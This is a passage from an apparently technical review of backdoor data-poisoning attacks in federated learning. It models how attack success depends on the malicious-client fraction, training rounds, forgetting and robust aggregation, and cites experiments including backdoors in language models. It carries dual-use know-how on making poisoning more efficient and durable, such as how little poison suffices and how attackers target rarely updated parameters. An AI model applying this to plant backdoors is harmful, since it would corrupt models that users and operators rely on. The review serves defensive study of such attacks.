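| Malicious clients out of 100 | Updates aimed at one backdoored model | Ordinary data poisoning |
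|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 11% |
| 5 | 64% | 18% |
| 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 15 | 73% | 42% |
| 20 | 76% | 51% |

One client with the aimed attack did slightly better than 15 with ordinary poisoning. The aimed attack's success rises fastest at the start and levels off towards the 86% that the backdoored model itself achieved. Ordinary poisoning starts near 10%, which a model without a backdoor would score on this measure if the ten classes are equally common, and rises almost linearly by about 2 points per client. Alignment may not fully explain the gap, since the aimed updates also come from a model that has already learned the backdoor. Success does not jump in either column, so coordinating the attackers reduced the number needed but did not create a threshold.

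## How a gradual signal gives a steep success curve while clean accuracy holds

A trigger changes a model's answer only when its influence outweighs the evidence for the input's true class. When the trigger falls just short, the model still answers correctly and the attack counts as a failure, but slightly more influence would make it a success. A steady increase in the trigger's influence can therefore leave the attack success rate near zero for a while and then raise it quickly.

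The target margin measures how close an input is to this change. It is the model's score for the attacker's target class minus its highest score for any other class, so it is negative when the attack fails and positive when it succeeds. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tracked margins in centrally trained models as the number of poisoned training examples increased. The average margin of five triggered inputs rose with that number, while the average margin of five clean inputs stayed constant. Five inputs is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in all of the paper's experiments.

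### A model simple enough to solve

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses a backdoor in a classifier simple enough for exact formulas. Inputs from the target class are scattered around a point +μ and inputs from the other class around −μ, with the same normally distributed noise. The attacker adds a trigger to some examples of the other class and relabels them as the target class. These poisoned examples make up a share φ of the training set. The trigger shifts an input by a distance α in a direction v at right angles to μ. (In data with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles.) The classifier multiplies each input by a vector of weights θ and chooses the target class if the resulting score is positive.

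Two numbers determine how this classifier behaves. The benign alignment, $h_\mu = \theta\cdot\mu$, is the average evidence for an input's true class. The trigger alignment, $h_v = \theta\cdot v$, is the amount that a trigger of length 1 adds to the score. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a class and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h_v - h_\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

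The numerator in the first formula is the average target margin of a triggered input.

Flynn and colleagues fixed the poisoned share and varied the strength of the training trigger. They found that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength, while attack success peaks and then declines. When the training trigger is very strong, the model can classify the poisoned examples easily with only a small weight on the trigger, so the weaker test trigger has little effect. They saw the same patterns when they trained ResNet-18, a deep network, to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 25 runs per setting. The trigger was a 2-by-2-pixel patch in a corner, and the poisoned share was 5%.

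The ResNet-18 experiment therefore supports the model's account of trigger strength but does not test how success depends on the amount of poison. In an appendix, the team varied φ from 0% to 50% on artificial data but reported only the two alignments, not the attack success rate.

### Attack success as the poisoned share grows

The same model gives a curve of attack success against φ. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, μ has length 3, and the trigger has strength 4 in both training and testing. Training data are unlimited, and nothing penalises large weights. The classifier minimises the average squared error, which is

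$$(1-\varphi)(1-h_\mu)^2 + \varphi\,(1 + h_\mu - 4h_v)^2 + \frac{h_\mu^2}{9} + h_v^2$$

The first term comes from clean examples and the second from poisoned ones, whose average score is $4h_v - h_\mu$. The last two terms are the variance of the scores, σ². Setting the derivatives to zero gives two linear equations:

$$\tfrac{10}{9}\,h_\mu - 4\varphi\,h_v = 1 - 2\varphi, \qquad (1+16\varphi)\,h_v - 4\varphi\,h_\mu = 4\varphi$$

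Solving them for several values of φ gives:

| Poisoned share φ | Trigger's effect, 4h_v | Evidence for true class, h_μ | Spread σ | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 2% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 9% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 47% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% | 98.2% |
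| 20% | 1.36 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 91% | 96.6% |

Between φ = 1% and φ = 5%, attack success rises by 45 percentage points and clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points, with no sudden jump in either. The trigger's effect also grows gradually, fastest at the start, when attack success barely changes, and more slowly afterwards. Attack success rises fastest between φ = 3% and φ = 4%, as the trigger's effect approaches the strength of the evidence for the true class.

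The curve also fails the test for a sharp threshold. Success reaches 10% at a share of about 2%, 50% at 5.3% and 90% at about 18%, so the rise from 10% to 90% is about three times as wide as the critical share. More data cannot narrow it, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

Less noise narrows the rise in attack success. With half the noise, attack success is 0.2% at φ = 0.5%, 15% at 1% and 75% at 2%. As the noise approaches zero, so does the width of the rise relative to the critical share, and the curve approaches a step. A very steep curve can therefore result from well-separated classes and a clear trigger, whatever the number of clients.

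The curve starts flat only if the trigger has to overcome evidence for the true class. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) studied an earlier version of the model in which the two classes have identical inputs and differ only in their labels. An unpoisoned classifier can then only guess, so it gives the attacker's answer on half of the triggered inputs. As the poisoned share increases from zero, success immediately rises linearly, then levels off.

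The critical share also depends on how much clean inputs vary along the trigger direction. If their standard deviation were a tenth as large, the attack would succeed on half of the triggered inputs at a share of about 0.06% instead of 5.3%. With no variation, any positive share would be enough, which fits the proof by Peinemann and colleagues that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor. Differences in this variation may partly explain why the amount of poison needed differs more than a hundredfold between published experiments.

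A nonsense string such as "cf" is close to a direction without variation, because clean text hardly ever contains it. Yet poisoning one client in ten had almost no effect in Zhao and colleagues' trivia experiment, whose triggers included such strings. In the model, training continues until the weights settle, and the experiment's 100 rounds may have been too few for that.

### From pooled data to federated averaging

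The calculation treats all training data as one pool. Federated averaging gives the same result if every client takes part in every round, takes a single gradient step on all of its data, and is weighted by its number of examples, because the weighted mean of the clients' gradients then equals the gradient on the pooled data. With several local steps, the results remain close if the steps are small, but not if clients train for a long time on very different data. The pooled calculation does not apply when attackers scale up their updates or the server uses robust aggregation.

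Suppose these conditions hold for ten equally large clients, and each malicious client poisons a fifth of its data, so that each adds 2 percentage points to φ. In the version with a noise of 1, attack success is 9% with one malicious client, 35% with two, 57% with three, 70% with four and 78% with five. An experimenter who tested only one and three malicious clients would see success jump from 9% to 57% while clean accuracy stayed above 98%, and might easily suspect a threshold.

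With unlimited data, attack success can depend only on the poisoned share. If it depends instead on the number of poisoned examples, as in the language models that Souly and colleagues studied, the curve's horizontal axis becomes that number, but the argument about margins stays the same.

### Steeper rises in real networks

Granziol and Flynn also trained a 110-layer network centrally on CIFAR-10 with different shares of poisoned images and two learning rates:

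| Poisoned share | Attack success, rate 0.01 | Clean accuracy | Attack success, rate 0.03 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 84.9% | 77.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.3% | 70.5% | 84.6% | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 90.2% | 84.1% | 95.4% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| 30% | 98.9% | 82.1% | 99.3% | 86.7% |

At the lower rate, tripling the poison from 0.1% to 0.3% raises success by 68 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points. This rise is as steep as those in the federated curves, even though no clients were involved. The paper's own linear model, in which the classes have identical inputs, cannot produce such a slow start, but the model with separated classes can. In its low-noise version, tripling the share from 0.5% to 1.5% raises success from 0.2% to 50%.

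At the higher learning rate, attack success is already 77% at the smallest share, so the steep part of the curve lies below 0.1%. The critical share therefore depends on how the model trains as well as on the data.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a rise over an even narrower range in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, also trained centrally. With 15 poisoned examples, attack success was barely distinguishable from no effect. It reached about 50% with 19 examples and exceeded 90% with 23, or 4.2% of the data. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8%.

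The Gaussian model cannot easily match this. For a fifth more poison to raise success from 50% to 90%, the class centres would have to lie more than ten times the noise away from the decision boundary. Such a classifier would make practically no mistakes on clean inputs, but the language models got 3% to 6% of them wrong. Perhaps those mistakes came from a few unusual or mislabelled inputs, and the other inputs were very well separated. Deep networks change their internal features during training, which could strengthen the response to a trigger in a way that a linear classifier cannot reproduce. Success also varied strongly between random seeds in the middle of the rise, so the 50% average may combine runs where the backdoor mostly worked with runs where it mostly failed.

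### Why clean accuracy holds

A model can have a low average error on training data that includes poisoned examples and still ignore the trigger, because those examples are rare. Let R be the average error and φ the poisoned share of the data. The error on clean inputs can be at most R/(1 − φ), and the error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, can be at most R/φ. If R is 2%, the limit on clean error is 2.02% at φ = 1% and 2.2% at φ = 10%. The limit on triggered error is 20% at φ = 10%, but there is no limit at φ = 1%, since the model could miss the attacker's label on every triggered input. For a fixed R, adding poison therefore forces the model to learn the backdoor long before it raises the limit on clean error much.

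*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proves upper bounds on the error that contain these two factors and a further term, which shrinks as the trigger moves poisoned inputs further from clean ones. Upper bounds cannot locate a critical share. Wang and colleagues say the smallest share with which an attack can succeed remains unclear, and they suspect it depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

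*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) derives a similar asymmetry from margins. If each poisoned example independently shifts the margin of triggered inputs by a positive amount on average, the chance that the attack fails falls exponentially with the number of poisoned examples, while clean accuracy falls at most in proportion to their share of the data. Independence is a strong assumption, because in the Gaussian model each additional poisoned example has less effect than the one before, since the classifier has already learned part of the backdoor.

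The backdoor also does little harm on clean inputs, because they lack the trigger. In the Gaussian calculation, clean accuracy falls only because clean inputs vary slightly at random along the trigger direction, and the weight on the trigger turns this variation into noise. Flynn and colleagues estimated that the trigger direction accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the scores of a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the data poisoned (an appendix gives 10%). Souly and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model kept high accuracy on clean inputs and on inputs with something that only resembled the trigger.

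Malicious clients usually train on clean data too. In the trivia experiment, 90% of an affected client's examples were ordinary questions with correct answers, so its updates also trained the model on the main task.

Most clean inputs also lie far from the decision boundary, so a small change in their scores does not change the prediction. In the Gaussian model, poisoning 20% of the data lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to 96.6%. With half the noise, accuracy stays above 99.9%.

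Another common explanation is that large networks have more parameters than their main task needs, and this spare capacity may be able to store a backdoor without disturbing anything else. According to Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2021 work by Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum supports part of this idea by showing that linear models with surplus parameters can memorise more backdoor data and are easier to attack.

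But simple classifiers can also learn a backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested them on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with up to 20% of the data poisoned. Attack success was at least 96.7% in every test. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points on digits. The largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points, for a linear support vector machine, which has little capacity to spare. These classifiers need an input direction that the main task hardly uses, such as the brightness of a corner.

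Large networks can also lose accuracy. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, reports that an 18-layer network correctly classified 99% of a set of clean images when 5% of its training data were poisoned, but only 92% when 10% were poisoned. Granziol and Flynn's network lost almost no accuracy at 10%, so the loss must depend on more than network size and the share of data poisoned.

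### Navigation agents that got worse at their task

A federated experiment with navigation agents shows that clean accuracy does not always hold. In *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2022) trained agents to follow written instructions through photographed houses. Each of 61 houses was a client, and 12 took part in each round. The trigger was a pattern of random noise added to one of the views from which the agent chooses its next step. Malicious clients taught the agent to walk towards the view with the trigger and ignore the instructions.

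By default, five clients were malicious and added the trigger at about 30% of steps. Two widely used attacks already lowered ordinary performance in this setting. With one of the two agents tested, in houses it had not seen before, the results were:

| Attack | Routes completed without the trigger | Triggered steps that followed the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 5% |
| BadNets | 42.1% | 89% |
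| Distributed trigger | 44.2% | 57% |
| The team's own attack | 46.5% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues' own attack did no measurable harm to ordinary performance with five malicious clients. With 20 or more, ordinary performance fell so much that they no longer counted the attack as a successful backdoor. At 20 malicious clients, about a third of the total, roughly 10% of all training steps carried the trigger. When five malicious clients added the trigger to at least half of their steps, ordinary success fell by nearly 6 points for one agent and nearly 3 for the other, and the backdoor did not become more effective.

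The usual reasons for stable accuracy are weaker here. A client that poisons half of its steps trains on the main task with only the other half. Even without an attack, the agent in the table completed fewer than half of the routes in new houses, so it probably made many of its decisions by small margins. Small losses in the accuracy of each decision also add up along a route. If an agent must make six correct choices in a row, lowering the accuracy of each choice from 98% to 96% reduces the share of completed routes from 89% to 78%.

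### Jumps created by the measure

The same compounding can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain reports that language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow. Suppose an answer has five tokens (the units of text a model produces one at a time) and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a larger model gets each token right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 59%.

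Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on whole answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing similar measures.

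Attack success is a measure of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes such a measure as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a fixed threshold. For a backdoor, the score is the target margin and the threshold is zero. If the attacker's answer has several tokens, the attack succeeds only if the model produces all of them. This requirement probably steepens the curve less than it would if the tokens were independent, because a model that has produced the first token of a memorised answer is likely to continue with the rest.

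Later work found sudden changes that the choice of measure does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice tests with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only once the model's general prediction error fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training in several continuous statistics of the models' output text.

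*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) is more relevant to backdoor experiments when some runs succeed and others fail. It reports that on some tasks, models trained with different random seeds split into two groups, one that performed well and one that performed poorly. The two groups remained when a continuous error score replaced exact-match accuracy. If backdoored models behave similarly, a smooth margin curve averaged over seeds could hide two distinct outcomes.

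Experimenters could settle much of this by recording the target margin of every triggered test input in every run. For a language model, the equivalent margin is the log-probability of the attacker's answer minus that of the correct answer. In the Gaussian model, the average margin rises from −0.90 without poison to −0.62 at φ = 1%, nearly a third of the way to zero, while attack success is only 2%. With 100 test inputs, an experimenter would see about two successes instead of none, which could easily be chance, but the change in the average margin would be about nine times its standard error.

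If the margin explanation is right, the average margin should rise steadily with the malicious fraction, even where attack success is still near zero. If the margin instead jumped between two closely spaced fractions, or if runs split into two groups with very different margins, the steep success curve would have to come from training, for example from bistability.

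## Accumulation and forgetting over training rounds

A backdoor usually builds up over many rounds. Malicious updates strengthen it, while honest training weakens it. Attack success depends on the balance between the two and on how long training has run, so the critical fraction measured after 10 rounds can differ from the one measured after 1,000.

*Neurotoxin* (2022), which introduced a backdoor attack designed to last, explains forgetting with a simple case in which the attacker's model differs from the shared model in a single parameter. After the attacker leaves, any honest client that uses this parameter for the main task may change it back, and the chance that the attacker's change survives falls with every round. The attack therefore targets parameters that honest clients rarely change.

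### A linear model of growth and fading

Let b(t) be the strength of the backdoor after round t. In each round, honest training removes a share d of it, and malicious clients add an amount equal to their fraction ρ:

$$b(t+1) = (1-d)\,b(t) + \rho$$

This is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience and not fitted to any experiment. It also spreads the malicious updates evenly, whereas random sampling leaves some rounds with none. Starting from a clean model, the strength after T rounds is

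$$b(T) = \rho\,\frac{1-(1-d)^T}{d}$$

Suppose that the attack succeeds once b reaches 2. The malicious fraction needed is then:

| Rounds of training | 5% forgotten per round (d = 0.05) | Nothing forgotten (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 20% |
| 20 | 16% | 10% |
| 50 | 11% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% |

Without forgetting, any positive fraction of malicious clients is eventually enough for the attack to succeed. With forgetting, the critical fraction settles at 2d, or 10%. Below that, honest training comes to remove the backdoor as fast as the attackers add to it, and b never reaches 2. A fraction slightly above 10% can look safe for a long time. At ρ = 11%, the attack fails for 46 rounds and succeeds from the 47th.

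Longer training moves the rise in attack success to lower fractions but does not sharpen it. After any given number of rounds, b is proportional to ρ. If attack success is a fixed S-shaped function of b, changing the number of rounds only stretches or shrinks the graph of success against ρ horizontally, so the width of the rise relative to the critical fraction stays the same.

After the attackers leave, the backdoor strength b shrinks by 5% per round. A backdoor that settled at ρ = 20% has a strength of 4 and falls below 2 after 14 rounds, while one that settled at ρ = 40% takes 28 rounds to do so. A larger malicious fraction therefore makes the backdoor last longer, even in a model with only one steady state.

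### Experiments stopped early and attacks spaced apart

*Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured backdoor success after only ten rounds of attack. Each round had ten clients, one to four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, success was 69% with one malicious client, 82% with two, 84% with three and 86% with four. On MNIST, success was zero with one malicious client, but the backdoor worked with two or more.

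On MNIST, attack success appears to have a threshold between 10% and 20% malicious clients. Lin and colleagues explain that the attack needs more rounds with one malicious client, and they observe that success grows faster at higher fractions. If they are right, the apparent threshold would move below 10% in a longer run. Their explanation is plausible but untested, because they do not give success rates for a longer run at 10%.

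Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) report a similar pair of results in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. Their attack finds the few layers of a network that carry most of the backdoor and poisons only those. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images divided unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attack worked with 2% malicious clients, or one malicious update every five rounds, but failed with 1%, or one every ten rounds. They suggest that averaging with honest updates may have neutralised the rarer attacks.

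The linear model can produce this contrast without any abrupt change. Suppose each attack adds *a* to the backdoor's strength, and honest training removes 5% of that strength per round. With an attack every five rounds, the strength eventually moves between 3.4*a* and 4.4*a*. With an attack every ten rounds, it moves between 1.5*a* and 2.5*a*. If the backdoor works at strengths of 3*a* or more, attacking every five rounds eventually keeps it working in every round, while attacking every ten rounds never makes it work.

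Comparing only two fractions cannot show how abrupt the change was. Zhuang and colleagues ran this comparison only under two defences that reject unusual updates, so the attack might still work at 1% under plain averaging. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on attack frequency, less frequent attacks delayed the backdoor but did not prevent it, which is consistent with slow forgetting.

### How honest clients train changes the outcome

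The rate of forgetting depends partly on the settings that honest clients use. Lachnit and Karame tested this with a fixed malicious fraction of 10%. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with honest clients for 1,000 rounds, let the attackers take part for 200 rounds and then continued with honest clients for another 4,000. They measured the backdoor's average success rate during the attack and its 50% lifespan, which is the number of rounds from the end of the attack to the last round in which the success rate exceeds 50%.

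They tried four attacks. A3FL optimises its trigger. Chameleon makes triggered images resemble the target class inside the network, DarkFed trains on synthetic data, and FCBA splits the trigger into combinations of smaller pieces. The table shows how much the highest success rate and longest lifespan fell when honest clients raised their learning rate tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, or their weight decay tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001. (Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step.)

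| Attack | Learning rate: fall in success | Learning rate: fall in lifespan | Weight decay: fall in success | Weight decay: fall in lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 4 points | 87% | 2 points | 96% |
| Chameleon | 52 points | 100% | 5 points | 70% |
| DarkFed | 41 points | 97% | 14 points | 100% |
| FCBA | 32 points | 100% | 10 points | 62% |

These are the attackers' best results across the tested values of their own learning rate or weight decay, so honest clients can limit a backdoor whichever of those values the attackers choose. Weight decay has a much larger effect on how long a backdoor lasts than on how well it works during the attack. When success is near its ceiling, a somewhat weaker backdoor may work almost as well, but its success rate may fall below 50% much sooner.

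More local training by honest clients also weakened the backdoors. When honest clients made 20 passes through their data per round instead of two, the highest success rate fell by 13 points for A3FL and 62 for Chameleon, and lifespans fell by more than 91%. The need to preserve clean accuracy limits how far honest clients can adjust their training. A learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05, but raising momentum, which carries part of each training step into the next, lowered it by up to 25 points.

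Lachnit and Karame then chose one combination of honest clients' settings for all four attacks and let the attackers retune their own. Without any defence, Chameleon's average success fell from 72% with the original settings to 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 85%. A malicious fraction of 10% was therefore well above Chameleon's critical fraction under the original settings but apparently below it under the new ones. A3FL still succeeded more than 80% of the time, but its lifespan fell from at least 1,000 rounds, the longest period measured, to 14.

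Test settings can therefore exaggerate an attack's strength. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate dropped sharply just as the attack began. When Lachnit and Karame used a constant rate of 0.02 instead, average post-attack success fell by about 42% and the lifespan by up to 79%, although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%.

These experiments kept the malicious fraction at 10%, so they do not show how the curve of attack success against malicious fraction moves. The linear model predicts that doubling the rate of forgetting doubles the long-run critical fraction. Sweeping the malicious fraction at two or three learning rates for the honest clients would test this prediction directly.

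### A second stable state

The linear model settles to one strength for each malicious fraction, whatever the starting point, so it cannot produce a discontinuous jump in strength or hysteresis. A backdoor that helps itself grow could produce both. Suppose malicious updates have almost no effect on a clean model but nearly their full effect on one where the backdoor is already strong. In continuous time, a simple equation with this property is

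$$\frac{db}{dt} = \rho\,\frac{b^2}{1+b^2} - d\,b$$

This too is only an illustration. The strength stops changing at b = 0 and, if ρ is at least 2d, at

$$b = \frac{\rho \pm \sqrt{\rho^2 - 4d^2}}{2d}$$

The larger of these two values is a stable backdoor, and the smaller is a tipping point. With d = 0.05:

| Malicious fraction ρ | Tipping point | Stable backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | None |
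| 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12% | 0.54 | 1.86 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 3.73 |
| 40% | 0.13 | 7.87 |

At ρ = 20%, a backdoor that starts at strength 0.2 fades away, while one that starts at 0.3 grows to 3.73. If ρ then falls slowly, the second backdoor's strength shrinks to 1 at ρ = 10% and collapses to zero just below that.

Raising ρ does not reverse the collapse, because b = 0 is stable at every malicious fraction. Taken literally, the equation says that a clean model would stay clean even if every client were malicious. To produce a jump on the way up, malicious updates must have at least a small effect on a clean model. Adding a constant c achieves this:

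$$\frac{db}{dt} = \rho\left(c + \frac{b^2}{1+b^2}\right) - d\,b$$

With c = 0.05 and d still 0.05, slowly increasing ρ raises the strength smoothly to about 0.24. At ρ = 11.5%, it jumps to about 1.9. When ρ is then lowered, the backdoor persists until ρ reaches 9.0%, where the strength drops from about 0.9 to 0.1. Between 9.0% and 11.5%, the outcome depends on the model's history.

This range shrinks to between 8.2% and 8.4% when c = 0.1 and disappears once c exceeds 1/8, leaving a steep but continuous curve. Self-reinforcement alone is therefore not enough for hysteresis. In this equation, malicious updates must also start with less than a ninth of the effect they have on a strongly backdoored model.

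### Evidence on self-reinforcement

Malicious clients that train normally on poisoned data add less and less to the backdoor as the model learns the trigger. This is because classifiers generally learn by reducing cross-entropy, an error measure for which the push towards the attacker's answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The value of 1 − p falls from 0.99 when p is 1% to 0.01 when p is 99%.

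*Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) describes this effect in an experiment with one malicious client that poisoned a third of its data. At a high learning rate, the client's gradients rose and fell sharply in most rounds. The paper attributes these swings to a cycle. Once the shared model has learned the backdoor, the malicious client contributes little and honest clients dominate. The backdoor then weakens, the malicious client's error grows, and its influence returns.

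Zhuang and colleagues saw a similar cycle when honest clients trained their models to ignore possible triggers. Attack success fell as this training removed the backdoor, then rose again when the malicious clients' larger error led them to replace the model. In both cases the malicious contribution shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger, the opposite of what the second model assumes. If growth always slows as b rises while forgetting speeds up, the two can balance at only one value of b, so a model with a single variable cannot have two stable states.

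Attacks that scale up their updates also contradict the assumption that backdoor success rises slowly at first. In experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one manipulated update raised success on a clean model to nearly 100%.

Self-reinforcement is more plausible early in ordinary data poisoning. In a deep network, an early layer has to detect the trigger and a later layer has to turn the detection into the attacker's answer. Training strengthens each connection faster when the other is already strong. Suppose the two have equal strength, their product b is the response to the trigger, and the malicious push is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − b. If honest training removes a share d of each connection per round, then

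$$\frac{db}{dt} = 2b\,\big[\rho\,(1-b) - d\big]$$

Growth speeds up at first and slows later, as in a simple model of an epidemic. Below ρ = d, the backdoor dies out. Above it, any trace of a backdoor grows until the response reaches b = 1 − d/ρ. With d = 0.05, the final response is zero at ρ = 5%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.75 at 20%. The curve has a kink at 5% but no jump, and it is the same whether ρ rises or falls. Early self-reinforcement can therefore produce a true critical fraction without hysteresis. The kink becomes sharper as the number of rounds grows, but adding clients would not sharpen it.

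### Persistence after the attackers leave

Some attacks leave backdoors that last for hundreds of rounds after the attackers stop. This persistence is better evidence of slow forgetting than of bistability, because b fades to zero once ρ is zero in both the linear model and the self-reinforcing one. The second stable state exists only while enough attackers remain to maintain it.

*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* claims that a backdoor becomes nearly irreversible above a small malicious fraction. The paper's attack, EDBA, adjusts its trigger during training to keep the backdoor separate from the main task. In tests of different malicious fractions on Tiny-ImageNet with 200 clients, attack success quickly approached 100% when 15% or 25% of clients were malicious. But the malicious clients remained in the federation throughout training,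 so the tests do not show whether the backdoor would have survived without them.

Another test in the same paper suggests that any threshold for a working backdoor lies well below 10%, the lowest fraction in the sweep. One compromised client took part in every tenth round for 200 rounds, so about one update in 100 was malicious. The attack success rate still reached 91% on Tiny-ImageNet data divided unevenly among clients.

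The test that removed the attackers used CIFAR-10 and FLAME, a defence that filters out suspicious updates and adds noise. The paper reports stable performance for over 1,000 rounds. This is good evidence that EDBA's backdoor resists forgetting, but the test did not compare different fractions of malicious clients. The claim that larger groups of attackers leave longer-lasting backdoors also fits the linear model, where doubling ρ from 20% to 40% doubles how long the backdoor lasts.

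*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) followed a backdoor for roughly 900 rounds after the attack. In every round, all four clients trained a detector of crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One client, which held 38% of the clients' data, was compromised. It labelled anomalies in low light as normal, changed only the parameters that training had updated least, and scaled its update by 1.5. The attack began in round 50 of 1,000. The team repeated each of 20 configurations five times.

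Under plain averaging, continuous attacks reached a mean peak success rate of 77% and lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points during the attack. Sparse attacks, which poisoned only some rounds, reached 57% and lowered it by 1.7 points. Kaur and colleagues call the persistence "threshold-dependent", but the thresholds are levels of attack success and not malicious fractions. For the most persistent sparse attack, the time until success stayed below each level was:

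| Success rate | Rounds after the attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 30% | 40 |
| 25% | 250 |
| 20% | Not within 919 |

(Twenty rounds is the shortest time the measure can give.)

Success falls quickly and then levels off above 20%. The team interprets this as a backdoor that has stabilised rather than disappeared. It may instead be the detector's ordinary error rate, because ordinary errors count as attack successes when there are only two classes. The paper does not report how many low-light anomalies the detector missed before the attack. Success levels off at similar values after very different attacks, which also suggests ordinary errors. If success is returning to such a level, the time it takes to fall below a threshold grows rapidly as the threshold approaches that level, even without a second stable state.

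The headline figure of 336 rounds above 25% needs the same caution. It counts every individual round after a sparse attack when success was at least 25%. On average, success settled below 25% after only 120 rounds. Both figures can be correct if the second uses a smoothed curve, because success varied by about 6 points from round to round. Even if no backdoor remained, a rate that fluctuated around 23% would exceed 25% in more than a third of 919 rounds, which is close to the 336 observed.

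The evidence that sparse attacks last longer is also mixed. Under plain averaging, their success rate took 120 rounds on average to settle below 25%, compared with 82 for continuous attacks. Under FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the shared model, sparse attacks faded sooner, taking 119 rounds compared with 136 for continuous ones.

A falling learning rate can make a backdoor permanent too. In the main experiments by Lachnit and Karame, honest clients multiplied their learning rate by 0.999 after every round, so it fell by more than 98% over the 4,000 rounds after the attack. If forgetting slowed in proportion, a backdoor that initially lost 0.1% of its strength per round would keep about 37% of its strength however long training continued. Forgetting would also stop if the backdoor used parameters that honest training never changed. In either case, a backdoor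 of any strength would leave a lasting trace, whereas bistability would push different starting strengths towards one of two values.

None of these studies demonstrates hysteresis, because no experiment started from a backdoored model and lowered the malicious fraction without reducing it to zero. The strongest persistence results come from experiments that removed every attacker. The runs by Lian and colleagues that split between success and failure do not demonstrate hysteresis either, because their seeds may have differed in other ways.

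The earlier test, which starts one run from a clean model and another from a backdoored model, could answer the question if the honest learning rate stayed constant. In the self-reinforcing model with c = 0.05 and ρ at 10%, the two runs would settle at strengths of about 0.14 and 1.46. In the linear model, they would end at the same strength, with 95% of the initial gap gone after 59 rounds. If forgetting were much slower, the gap could take thousands of rounds to close.

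## Thresholds set by robust aggregation rules

In a plain average, each malicious client adds the same share however many other clients are malicious, so no malicious fraction is special. Many robust aggregation rules depend instead on where most of the updates lie. Such a rule can limit malicious updates while they are a minority and pass them on undiluted once they are the majority, which can create a threshold even in a model that would otherwise respond smoothly to the malicious fraction.

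Robust aggregation rules come from research on Byzantine failures, in which some machines in a network may send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one such machine can give a weighted average any value the attacker chooses. The attacker only needs to know the other updates and send whatever makes up the difference. The breakdown point of a rule is the malicious fraction beyond which it guarantees nothing, so for plain averaging it is zero.

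### Median, trimmed mean and clipping

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' changes to each parameter. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share β of the largest values and the same share of the smallest, then averages the rest.

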